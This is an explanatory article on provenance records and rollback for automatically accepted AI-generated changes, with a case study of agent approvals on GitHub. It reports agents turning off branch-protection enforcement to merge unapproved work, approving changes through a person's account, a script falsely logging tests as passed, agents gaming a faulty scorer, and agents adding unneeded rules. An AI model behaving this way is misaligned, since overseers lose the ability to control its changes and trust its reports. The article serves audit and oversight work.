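# Provenance logging and rollback for automatically accepted model and code changes

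## What is an automatically accepted change, and why keep a record of it?

After software or an AI model is first built, programmers continue to fix faults in the code, reword the model's instructions and train the model further. Usually a person reviews each change before it takes effect, but some AI development pipelines skip this step. In these pipelines, a model or script, the *generator*, proposes a change. A test suite, a benchmark or another model, the *evaluator*, scores it. A rule, the *acceptance gate*, accepts or rejects the change based on its score, and an accepted change becomes part of the version in use. Acceptance is automatic when no person makes the decision at the time, even if people wrote the gate's rule earlier.

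If an ordinary change turns out to be harmful, an investigator can ask the reviewer why it looked acceptable. An automatically accepted change has no reviewer, so the investigator needs an entry written at the time that states what the change was, who or what proposed and accepted it, and on what evidence. This entry is the change's *provenance record*. The *provenance log* is the ordered collection of these entries, including those for candidates that the gate rejected.

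### Version control

Most of the vocabulary comes from version control, the software programmers use to keep the past states of a project. Git is the most common example.

A *commit* is a saved state of the project's files, together with an author's name, a date, a short message and the identifier of the previous commit. Git computes each commit's own identifier from these contents. A reader can follow the identifiers back to the start of the project, and this chain of earlier commits is a version's *lineage*.

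A *diff* shows the differences between two versions, line by line. If a programmer raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 300, the diff marks the old line as removed and the new line as added, and omits the thousands of unchanged lines. A reader can get through this diff in seconds, but judging the change can take much longer because the reader has to know what else depends on the time limit.

A *branch* is a separate line of commits that starts from a shared commit. Programmers and coding agents work on branches so that half-finished work does not disturb the main version. A *merge* brings the branch's changes into the main version. If both sides have edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and a person or program has to choose between the edits. In many projects, a proposed change is accepted when it is merged, and everyone else's work then starts from the version that includes it.

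Version control offers two ways to undo a change. A *revert* is a new commit that applies the old diff backwards, so the time limit returns to 30 and all later work stays. A *rollback* returns the whole system to an earlier version and discards all later changes. Reverting loses less work, but it can fail if later commits have edited the same lines or rely on them.

Version control works poorly for model weights. A trained language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of them at one point in training. Engineers can store a checkpoint, label it and go back to it, much as they would with a commit. But they can't get a useful diff, because subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives billions of small differences, none of which a person can interpret on its own. They can't do a proper merge either, because although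 they can average two sets of weights, no program can show them where two training runs conflict. Checkpoints are also large (70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes), which is a reason to keep fewer of them. And the weights don't include the data and settings that produced them, so someone has to save those separately.

### The loop

Write *S<sub>t</sub>* for the state of the system at round *t*, *u<sub>t</sub>* for the update that the generator proposes, and *e<sub>t</sub>* for the evaluator's results. The gate *G* returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Then

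$$
S_{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
\text{Apply}(S_t, u_t) & \text{if } G(e_t) = 1,\\
S_t & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A survey of coding agents that modify themselves, by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, has nearly the same formula: an accepted candidate replaces the agent's current configuration, and otherwise the current one stays. (A coding agent is a language model with the means to read files, edit them and run programs.)

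In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 30 of the 50 tasks in a benchmark, and the gate accepts any candidate that solves more than the current version.

- In round 1 the generator proposes that the agent should retry any command that fails. The candidate solves 33 tasks, and the gate accepts it.
- In round 2 the generator proposes shorter instructions. The candidate solves 31 tasks, which beats the original agent but not the current one, so the gate rejects it.
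- In round 3 the generator adds a tool for querying a customer database. The database often drops its connection, so the tool works only because the agent now retries. The candidate solves 36 tasks, and the gate accepts it.

The agent now in use is Apply(Apply(*S*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub>), *u*<sub>3</sub>). Removing the retry rule would leave Apply(*S*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>3</sub>), which no evaluator has scored. The state contains no trace of the candidate rejected in round 2, so unless it was logged, nobody will know that the generator produced it.

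A change may also be accepted some time before it affects any work. Zhou and colleagues separate four events, which happen in order, though some may coincide: the agent observes feedback, the system proposes an update, the system adopts it, and later work uses it. The gaps between these events vary a lot. In their survey, Live-SWE-agent writes new tools for itself during a repair and uses them before the repair is finished, while SWE-Exp draws lessons from an attempt only after it ends. Adopting a change early makes use of fresh feedback but relies on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader checks but delays the benefit. For someone tracing a fault, the adoption date is only the earliest point at which the change could have done damage.

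Systems that modify themselves are older than language models, and they have used different checks to decide which changes to keep. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own rules of thumb. Its success depended heavily on a user who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which enforced long-term gains in reward by backtracking to undo a learning system's self-modifications. Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine (2003), a theoretical design, has the strictest check, because it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Current systems rely on tests instead of proofs. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits its own source code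 and scores each variant on coding tasks.

Few of these research systems use evidence from people. Zhou and colleagues labelled 108 methods by the kinds of evidence each uses to construct or select its updates. Ninety-nine used the results of running code, 43 used the judgments of another model, and five used human judgments such as code-review comments.

### Code, harness and weights

The state *S* can contain three different kinds of thing, and the kind makes a large difference to an investigator.

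*Application code* is the program the agent is working on, such as a website, a payroll system, or a faster sorting routine. A person can read the diff, and the tests run the changed code directly. If the code is wrong, the error affects that program and whatever uses it.

The *harness* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: code, prompts, tools, stored notes and settings. Ren and colleagues call it the scaffold and define an agent as the pair of model weights and scaffold. A harness edit is also text, and may be only a sentence long, but it takes effect through the model's later decisions, on tasks that may not resemble those in the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues remark that the reach of such an edit is more informative than its size in code. They cite an experiment, *Phantom Guardrails*, in which permanent rules were added to the harness in 15 of 60 runs in response to failures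 that had never happened. A reviewer could read all of those rules and find nothing wrong with the wording. Undoing a harness edit is mechanically as easy as undoing a code edit, but it doesn't undo the application code that the agent wrote while the edit was in force.

*Model weights* are harder still to trace and reverse. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, costly and global in their effects, whereas scaffold edits are typically faster to make and easier to reverse. If an agent consults a stored note before making a bad decision, a log can record the lookup, and an investigator can find the note. A lesson trained into the weights influences decisions without any lookup to log. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is simple if someone kept it, but removing one bad lesson while keeping everything the model learned afterwards is difficult because the lesson isn't stored as a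 separate entry that can be deleted.

This ordering is a tendency, and Zhou and colleagues say the same of their version. A one-line harness edit that lets an agent send payments could do more lasting damage than a small training run when the previous day's checkpoint is still on disk. Researchers have so far worked mostly on the layers that are easier to reverse. Of the survey's 108 methods, 14 mainly update weights, and the rest change parts of the harness. These counts come from papers and may not match what companies run.

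### What an investigator asks

In the invented agent's case, staff find duplicate customer records in the database a month after round 3. The agent had been rerunning commands that had partly succeeded the first time. An investigator would want answers to six questions.

- What changed? The retry rule from round 1, as an exact diff.
- What proposed it? A particular version of a particular model, working from particular instructions. The same generator may have made the same proposal to other agents.
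- What accepted it? The gate, under the rule in force that day, with no person involved.
- On what evidence? A score of 33 against 30 on 50 tasks. The margin is thin enough to be luck, and the benchmark contained no task in which repeating a command does harm.
- What was built on it? The database tool from round 3, and everything the agent has produced since round 1.
- Can it be undone? A revert would break the database tool. A rollback to the original agent would lose the tool altogether. Neither would remove the duplicate customers.

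An ordinary Git history would show what changed and list the later commits. It might not contain the scores, the gate's rule or the generator's version, and the list of later commits would not by itself show that the database tool needs the retries. These facts are easy to save when the gate makes its decision, but reconstructing them a month later may be impossible, for example if the provider has since withdrawn the model that made the proposal.

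### How much code this concerns

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at some leading AI companies. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic's filing to go public, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. According to the same filing, the daily amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

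The 90% figure covers writing changes, which is separate from accepting them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, but *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that engineers had to approve this code. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic that month.

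Google DeepMind's figure is more relevant to who decides. About 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The other 12% or so had no such human input, though a person may still have approved them at the end. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Those decisions concern whole projects and models, and they don't determine who approves each edit.

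So none of these numbers measures how many changes were accepted without a person's approval, but they are a reason for a company to want fewer human approvals. If Anthropic's engineers tried to read every line of the code they now contribute, each would have over 45 times as much to read as in 2024. A company can have engineers read code less closely, or it can let a gate accept some of the changes, as Meta does with an automatic review system.

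## What should the record of one accepted change contain?

The record has fields for most of the investigator's six questions. Suppose the company in the invented case numbers every proposal, so that the retry rule from round 1 is 417, the shorter instructions that the gate rejected are 418, and the database tool is 419. The table gives the full record for change 417 and, beside each entry, a question that an investigator could not answer if the field were blank. Some fields identify a version by its *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the files. Any edit to the files produces a different hash.

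| Field | Entry for change 417 (invented) | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Harness version 8c1f, the original agent | What exactly did the generator edit? |
| Change | One line added to the agent's instructions: "If a command fails, run it again, up to three times." New version: d27a | What is different now? |
| Generator | Model P, build of 20 April 2026; prompt version 12; temperature (randomness) 0.7 | Where else might the same generator have made this proposal? |
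| Stated reason | Evidence: logs of failed tasks. Cause: dropped connections. Predicted fixes: tasks 7, 12, 19, 31, 38. Predicted harm: none | Did the change work for the reason given? |
| Evaluator | Benchmark version 5 (50 tasks); test program version 2.3; random seed 7; one run per task | Would today's tests give the same verdict? |
| Raw results | 33 tasks solved, against 30 for the parent. Newly solved: 7, 12, 19, 23, 31, 44. Newly failed: 3, 28, 40. Full output on file | Which tasks account for the higher score? |
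| Gate rule | Rule version 3: accept if the candidate solves more tasks than the current version | Why did this result lead to acceptance? |
| Decided by | The gate program, with no person involved. The head of the tools team approved rule 3 on 12 January 2026 | Who answers for the decision? |
| Time | 4 May 2026: proposed 09:14, accepted 09:52, first used 10:05 (UTC) | Which work could the change have affected? |
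| Undo | Remove the line and rerun the benchmark. This does not reverse commands the agent has already run | How can staff take the change out, and what will remain? |

If 417 were a weight update, the "change" field would hold the new checkpoint's hash instead of a diff, along with the training data and settings.

Record 417 doesn't include the database tool, which did not exist when the gate accepted that change. Staff shouldn't add it afterwards, because a record that people can edit later is weaker evidence. Record 419 should list 417 as a dependency of the tool, if the generator or a test has detected the dependency. A program can then find everything built on 417 by searching for records that list it.

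The last entry in the table includes a warning because a rollback can't reverse what an agent has done in the outside world, such as creating the duplicate customers (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*).

### Identifying the version

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, fit much of such a record into one line. Their system adjusts the prompts and settings around a video model whose weights stay fixed. Writing *h* for the hash, and otherwise keeping the notation of the loop above, each attempted change produces the record

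$$
T_t = \bigl(h(S_t),\; h(u_t),\; h(D_t),\; b_t,\; R_t,\; h(S_{t+1})\bigr).
$$

Here *D<sub>t</sub>* is the evidence the gate used, *b<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and *R<sub>t</sub>* holds the outcome of each required check, with reasons. After a rejection, the two state hashes must match, so a reader can confirm that the edit did not change the system.

SCOPE also rejects a proposal unless its recorded parent is the version now in use. This is useful when several generators work at once. If a generator had built the database tool on the original agent while the gate was accepting 417, the tool's score would come from an agent without retries, but the company would be about to run the tool on an agent with retries.

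The formula leaves out the generator, the time and who made the decision. A hash can only confirm that a file is the right one, so someone still has to keep the file.

Missing parents are a practical problem. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a C compiler over 1,019 archived sessions, with Git's chain of commits as the main record. To measure how much work had lasted, they had to exclude four sessions whose records lacked a parent. Of the other 1,015 sessions, 929 (92%) had contributed commits that were still part of the final version's history. Excluding four sessions hardly affects that percentage, but a missing parent would matter a good deal to someone tracing a fault to one of those sessions.

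Even when a diff is correct, the agent may not be running the change it shows. In *AgentEvolver* (2026), the developers rolled back version 1.0.3 of one agent because its prompt had not been changed as intended. They note that evaluating the intended text would not establish that the running agent used it. The version hash in the record should therefore be computed from the files that the agent loaded. *HarnessX* (2026) adds a check on behaviour by having each record name something that must appear in the agent's activity log if the edit has taken effect. For 417, that would be a failed command followed by the same command.

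### The evaluator's version and raw results

The record should identify the evaluator that produced the score, because the score is hard to interpret without it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that searches for new results in mathematics and science and can propose edits to its own harness. On one task, agents searched telescope data for signs of planets, and a program called the referee scored their claims. The agents found that the referee gave credit for glitches in the data. After Ganesan tightened the rules, the score for the same catalogue of claims fell from 94.5 points to 30.5.

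On another task, an agent set up a search for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. Fewer comparisons are better, but the agent entered the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and the best known one, with 180, scored 0.455. A record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364, and the system would have treated it as a regression. None of the automatic checks caught the mistake. If the log holds the raw count of comparisons, anyone can correct the scores with simple arithmetic. The Infinity Machine now stores its evaluators' raw output and recalculates the score whenever a program reads it.

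Some systems replace their evaluators on purpose. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the model that reviews an agent's work improves alongside the agent. Each score is stored with a list of the evaluators that influenced it, and when a better evaluator takes over, the program erases the scores that depended on the old one. This makes sense for the search because it avoids comparing candidates by two different standards, but an investigator needs the old score because the gate's decision was based on it. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) has a better rule for a permanent log. It treats the evaluator's version as part of the result, and a later evaluator's verdict can differ from the earlier one without overwriting it.

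The record should also include the number of runs, since an unchanged agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran unchanged agents twice under the same conditions in *RSIHub*, a framework for comparing methods of agent improvement. The two runs disagreed on 12.0% to 18.9% of tasks. On a 50-task benchmark, that is between six and about nine tasks. Change 417 altered the results of nine, so its results look much like those of a rerun with no change, which the totals of 33 and 30 would not have revealed. RSIHub's records include the number of trials and hashes of the evaluator and task set, and can also include the model's identity and the rule for retrying failed runs.

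Lonkar would add an easily forgotten field that records whether the generator had seen any results. If it had already seen how earlier candidates did on these 50 tasks, it may have fitted the retry rule to them, and the result of 33 is weaker evidence of how the rule would do on other tasks.

### Rejected candidates

Suppose the generator had tried 40 wordings of the retry rule before one beat the current version. The 39 failures would make it much more plausible that the last wording won by luck, but a log of accepted changes would leave them out and show only one proposal and one success.

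A rejected proposal can also be a warning about the generator, for example if the proposal included an edit to the tests. RSIHub archives failed attempts by type, such as empty proposals or edits to files outside the permitted set, so staff can look for repeated attempts of the same type.

Ganesan's accounts of the search for research results show how much failed attempts add to a record. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, 58 matched it, two did worse and five produced nothing valid. Eight of the 39 owed their gain at least partly to a faulty scorer that Ganesan later fixed. Three more runs are missing from the records because they were lost before scoring, two when the host machine failed and one when its terminal session died. A pipeline can avoid this kind of loss by writing an entry when an attempt starts and completing it when the attempt ends.

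### The Infinity Machine's gate

The Infinity Machine uses many of these fields in one system. Ganesan divides the system into a *genome*, which agents may change, and a *kernel*, which they may not. The genome contains the prompts, tools and stored advice, and the kernel contains the scoring programs, the gate and the version history. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the records of recent runs, looks for a weakness and proposes one edit, with a manifest of the evidence, the root cause and the predicted fixes.

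The kernel checks that the edit changes at most 12 files, all in the genome. It then compares the candidate with the current version on two groups of tasks. The held-in group has three programming problems, such as route planning, and the held-out group has two others. With Δ for the change in a group's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) and *c* for cost, the gate accepts only if

$$
\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge -0.03, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge -0.03, \qquad c_{\text{new}} \le 1.5\,c_{\text{old}}.
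$$

The band of 0.03 allows for noise, but it could also let small real losses build up over many edits. That is a reason to follow Lonkar and also compare important abilities with a fixed older version. If a gain exceeds 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, because a jump that large may well come from a broken test. After grading, the kernel compares the manifest's predictions with the results on each task, and it uses a version of the proposing agent less often if its predictions keep failing.

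So far this gate has evaluated only one change that the system derived itself. After 16 runs, the system wrote four pieces of advice, including one to list the approaches that earlier runs had tried and pick a new one. With the advice, the held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000. But the cost rose 2.02-fold, from $2.72 to $5.50, and the gate rejected the change. Ganesan notes that the gain was within noise. No edit from the proposing agent reached the gate, so the check on predictions has not yet been tested.

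The most consequential changes to the harness came from Ganesan, who rewrote the agents' search strategies by hand. These edits went into the kernel and bypassed the gate. A log of only automatic decisions would omit them, and a reader would attribute the later results to the wrong cause.

When the system writes a new task and evaluator for itself, it also logs who approved them and on what basis. One entry lists the kernel as the approver and three checks as the basis: the kernel had tried the evaluator on cases with known answers, another agent had tried to cheat the evaluator, and the kernel had rerun each attempted cheat. From this entry, an investigator can at least see that no person approved the task. The investigator also knows to examine those checks, because the sorting task with the backwards score passed the same ones.

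### Checking the stated reason

Change 417 shows how to score a prediction. The generator predicted that five tasks would improve, and four of them did, so its *precision* is 80%. Six tasks improved in total, so its *recall* is four out of six, or 67%. It predicted that no tasks would get worse, but three did.

Real generators have been less accurate at predicting the effects of their changes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, checked a model's predictions about its own harness edits over nine rounds on 89 tasks. The model predicted which tasks would be fixed with 33.7% precision and 51.4% recall, about five times what random guesses would achieve. It predicted which tasks would get worse with 11.8% precision and 11.1% recall, only about twice as good as chance. The predicted-effects field is worth keeping for the predicted fixes, but an entry of "predicted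 harm: none" is weak evidence that a change is safe.

Lin and colleagues put each edit in its own commit, which makes it possible to revert one and keep the rest. Attributing a result to one edit is harder when a round contains several. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the same method, applies the later check to the whole version. If two edits go in together and the score falls, the record may not show which one to remove.

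### A shared vocabulary

Companies and auditors can compare logs more easily if the fields have standard names. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard describes history in terms of *entities* (such as files), *activities* (which use and produce entities), and *agents* (the people or programs responsible). In these terms, harness versions 8c1f and d27a are entities, the edit is an activity, and the generator is an agent.

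Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory define a more specific vocabulary that can be translated into PROV. It has separate record types for evaluations, human interventions, and decisions to keep or discard a candidate, and it attaches each evaluation to the exact version judged. It also distinguishes between what a change descends from and what its generator only read. Change 417, for example, descends from version 8c1f. Its generator also read logs of failed tasks, but restoring those logs would not undo the change.

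Some of this detail can get lost in a plain PROV export, so Yin and colleagues recommend keeping evaluator versions and links to evidence as explicit fields. They judge a log by whether a program can use it to answer set questions, such as which evaluator accepted a result or what the system discarded, so a log that contains every prompt can still fail. They suggest testing the proposal by measuring whether reviewers find faults faster with these records, but do not report such a trial.

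### Rebuilding a version from the log

A bank can work out an account's balance by adding up its deposits and withdrawals. Software can treat its own state the same way, a design that programmers call *event sourcing*. The log holds events *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and a fixed function *f* computes each state from the one before:

$$
S_n = f(S_{n-1}, x_n).
$$

A program recovers an earlier version by starting from *S*<sub>0</sub> and replaying events until it reaches that version. *ESAA* (2026) applies this to coding agents. The agent only proposes diffs, and a program with no model in it validates and applies them.

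*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which extends the idea to everything an agent does. Each event has an identifier, a type, its contents, a timestamp, the name of whatever produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it, if any. Changes to the agent's rules are events too, so accepting 417 would be recorded in the same log as the commands that followed.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so ActiveGraph stores each answer under a hash of the full request, including the instructions, the messages and the model's name. During a replay, the program looks up the stored answer instead of calling the model again. Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies as possible investments. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls, and anyone can replay it from the stored answers in under 30 seconds and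 get an identical log.

Replay has two modes. In permissive mode, a request with no stored answer goes to a live model. In strict mode, the program compares each new event with the old log and stops at the first difference. A component that reads the computer's clock, for example, would pass a permissive replay but fail a strict one.

Replaying stored answers can show what the agent did after 417, but not what it would have done without the retry rule. To test that, ActiveGraph can *fork* the run by copying the log up to the event before 417 and continuing without the rule. The requests then start to differ from the stored ones, and new requests need a live model. The provider may have withdrawn the original model. Even if it is still available, its answers may vary, so one fork shows only one possible outcome. Saving the random seed doesn't solve this. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulation built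 on event sourcing, explains that a seed controls the simulator's own random choices but not an outside model's version, sampling or service behaviour.

Nakajima suggests that an agent could use forking to try out changes to itself, but has not built or tested a self-improving agent on ActiveGraph. ActiveGraph always replays a run from the first event, which becomes slow when there are a million events. SenWorld also saves full snapshots of its state, so an auditor can check a replay against them.

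### Storage, confidentiality and retention

The record of 417 would fit on a page. Most of the storage goes to the files it points to, such as test output, model answers and checkpoints. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails*, a thorough log of one model's development can run to terabytes. A hundred checkpoints of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier would alone take up 14 terabytes. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping identifiers and hashes for most items and fuller evidence for selected ones. That saves space, but nobody can rebuild a deleted checkpoint from its hash.

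Logs also collect secrets. The agent in the invented case queries a customer database, so its stored tool responses contain customers' details, and its prompts may reveal how the company builds its products. Wang and colleagues call for access controls, limits on retention, and redaction before anyone shares such logs. Yin and colleagues require that redaction remove the contents but leave the event visible, because otherwise a reader can't tell private evidence from missing evidence. Redaction has a price, though. If staff delete a stored model answer, a replay that reaches that point has to stop or call a live model. (Hash chains and signatures, which can expose secret deletions, belong to the question of tampering.)

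How long to keep all this depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Staff found the duplicate customers a month after accepting the database tool, so a 30-day limit could have deleted the evidence by then. A reasonable minimum is to keep the short record for as long as any version descended from the change is in use, and for some time afterwards, because damage can outlast the version that caused it. The company can delete bulky files sooner if it accepts the loss. Without the test output, for example, nobody can rescore the change. If 417 had been a weight update, deleting the parent checkpoint would remove the simplest way to undo it, so the log should record the date of the deletion.

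## Does the log show who decided to accept a change?

The company could easily fill in the "decided by" field in the record of change 417 because it wrote its own gate and knew who had approved the rule. A team that keeps its project on GitHub, a website that hosts Git projects, may rely on GitHub's list of approvals instead. Each approval names an account, but an agent can use a person's account, so the name doesn't establish whether the person or an agent approved the change.

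In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company's software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts. Prospective clients asked how these documents were protected, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a service company's controls.

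CC8.1, the change-management criterion in SOC 2 (which is not a law), covers how a company authorizes, tests, approves and implements changes (Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). The guidance in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) includes approving changes before they take effect and having an emergency process. A 2022 revision added separation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. The criterion doesn't require review by a second person, but Bashi AI chose to offer such reviews as its evidence.

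On GitHub, a programmer or agent proposes a merge by opening a *pull request*, a page that shows the diff and collects reviews and test results. Administrators can turn on *branch protection*, which blocks merges into a chosen branch until the pull request meets certain conditions. Bashi AI protected the main and production branches, requiring each pull request to pass a set of tests and be approved by an account other than the author's.

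The team had three people, Manji and two engineers. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. Most sessions wrote code, one coordinated the work and ran the merges, and one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. All of these sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which had administrator rights. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

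The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. An explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, appeared on 229 of the 657. Manji inferred the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly everything. Manji could check session transcripts for 342 of the 428, and an agent had opened 330 of those. The remaining 129 pull requests were 63 from a bot that updates outside software packages and 66 unmarked ones from the engineers, who also used agents.

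### Checking the approval and the tests

GitHub's records can show whether a merge had an approval and passing tests. Manji defines a *core gate property* for this and checks it as follows:

1. Find the pull request's final commit, which is the exact revision merged.
2. Look for an approval of that commit from an account other than the author's, submitted before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge and still be valid.
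3. Take the latest run of the required tests on that commit that started before the merge. It must have passed, and it must have finished before the merge.
4. The property holds if steps 2 and 3 both succeed.

The exact revision matters because a pull request can change after its review. Suppose an engineer approves it at 10:00, and an agent adds a commit at 10:05 and merges it at 10:06. The engineer never saw the last commit. The times matter too, because a test that passes after a merge can't have been a reason to merge.

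Branch protection should guarantee the property wherever it applies. Manji recomputed the property from GitHub's stored reviews and test runs, without assuming that protection had worked. This took about a thousand read-only requests, few enough for a team to repeat the check regularly. The table leaves out the package-updating bot.

| Period and destination | Merges | Merges with the property |
|---|---:|---:|
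| 21 July to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, main | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, other branches | 10 | 4 |

In the first period, administrators could merge without approval, and they usually did. The required tests had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no approval from another account. For another 22, the approval was for an earlier revision.

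The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September, but agents temporarily turned off its enforcement for individual merges. Once, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Most of the later cases fell under a recorded emergency change for security repairs. Of the 18 merges without the property in this period, 14 received approval afterwards and four never did. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure as a different finding from no approval.

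Agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. The account that let an agent approve a change also let it suspend the rule that required approval. Manji had to reconstruct this history from transcripts and the company's change log because the company's GitHub plan did not include API access to an audit log. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so a later investigation would have had much less evidence.

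Four merges in the same period also had false entries in the change log. The merge script recorded all four as having passed because, after a rerun of a failed job, it read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the required test result. GitHub's own records showed a failed run for three of them and no run before the merge for the fourth. Branch protection would have been a second barrier, but it was off. The team later changed the script to read the required result. A "tests passed" entry is therefore more useful if it identifies the run, so that a reader can check it.

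The six failures after 3 October came from a *stack*, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the one below. Agents had split a redesign of the product's interface into eight pull requests, with only the bottom one based on main. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting from the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when the agent merged the next six, each had been approved only at an earlier revision, and its tests had not run on the new one. The tests on those six revisions started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

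These merges went into working branches, which the company had deliberately left unprotected, so they broke no rule. When the combined change was ready for main, GitHub withdrew the old approval, and the engineer had to approve the new version. But GitHub's history records seven rapid merges under the technical lead's name, and it doesn't show whether the engineer read the combined 1,325 changed lines as closely as the separate parts.

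### Who made the decision?

All 263 merges into main from 3 October passed Manji's check, but for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through the lead's account. In 57 of these, the engineer's change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it, yet GitHub's record shows one person approving another person's work.

This was the intended workflow, so nobody had misused the account. An agent reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed, and submitted the approval as the lead. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji didn't record who made each decision, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 acceptances were automatic.

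A single account name may not show who prepared a change, who reviewed it, who decided to accept it, or who executed that decision. Manji lists what each source can establish for changes approved and merged through the lead's account. Execution has two rows because submitting an approval and merging are separate actions.

| Role | Evidence available | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared the change | Agent markers; the command that opened the pull request, in a transcript | How much of the change an agent wrote |
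| Reviewed it | The agent's review, in a transcript; engineers' answers to a survey | What any person read |
| Decided to accept it | None | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Executed: submitted the approval | Account in GitHub's record; session in a transcript | Nothing further |
| Executed: merged | Account in GitHub's record; session or script in a transcript | Who gave the instruction |

Better transcripts would add detail to most of these rows, but they might not show who made the decision. A transcript can show that an agent reviewed the code and then issued an approval command, but it might look the same if the lead had told the agent in a separate conversation to approve the change.

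The other 192 merges were approved from the engineers' accounts, which doesn't prove that a person reviewed them either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer reported using agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checking the findings and deciding whether to post the review. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, this engineer answered three out of five and the other answered four.

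Even when a person did make the decision, GitHub's record of the approval can leave out part of it. Just after the study period ended, one of the engineers approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, because the condition was only in the text of the reviews. Both changes were then merged through the lead's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants a condition to hold should request changes and approve only once the fix is in.

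The 27% figure is weak evidence about other companies because it comes from one repository, a team of three and two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and managed both engineers who answered the survey. Claude helped with the analysis and the writing, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. But one company is enough for the main finding, which is that GitHub recorded agents' approvals exactly as it would have recorded approvals by the person whose account they used.

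### Public repositories

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, had already found a similar gap between executing a merge and deciding on it. They examined 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, mostly from the middle of 2025. Automated accounts executed 54 of the merges (0.24%). In 33 of these, a person had completed a review first, so the automation was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the event log looks the same whether an agent decided to merge them or a person had set GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed.

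Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided on themselves, or 0.07% of the pull requests. Bashi AI's experience gives a reason to doubt that limit. The method identifies agents by GitHub's bot label or by words such as "copilot" and "claude" in the account name, so it counts an agent using a personal account as human. It would probably have classified nearly all the merges by Manji's agents as human. The data are also from 2025, before GitHub allowed approvals from its own AI reviewer to count.

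Chung and Hassan note that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review are identical in their data. A log could store how long the page was open or which files the reviewer viewed, but neither would show how much the reviewer understood.

### Recording the decision separately

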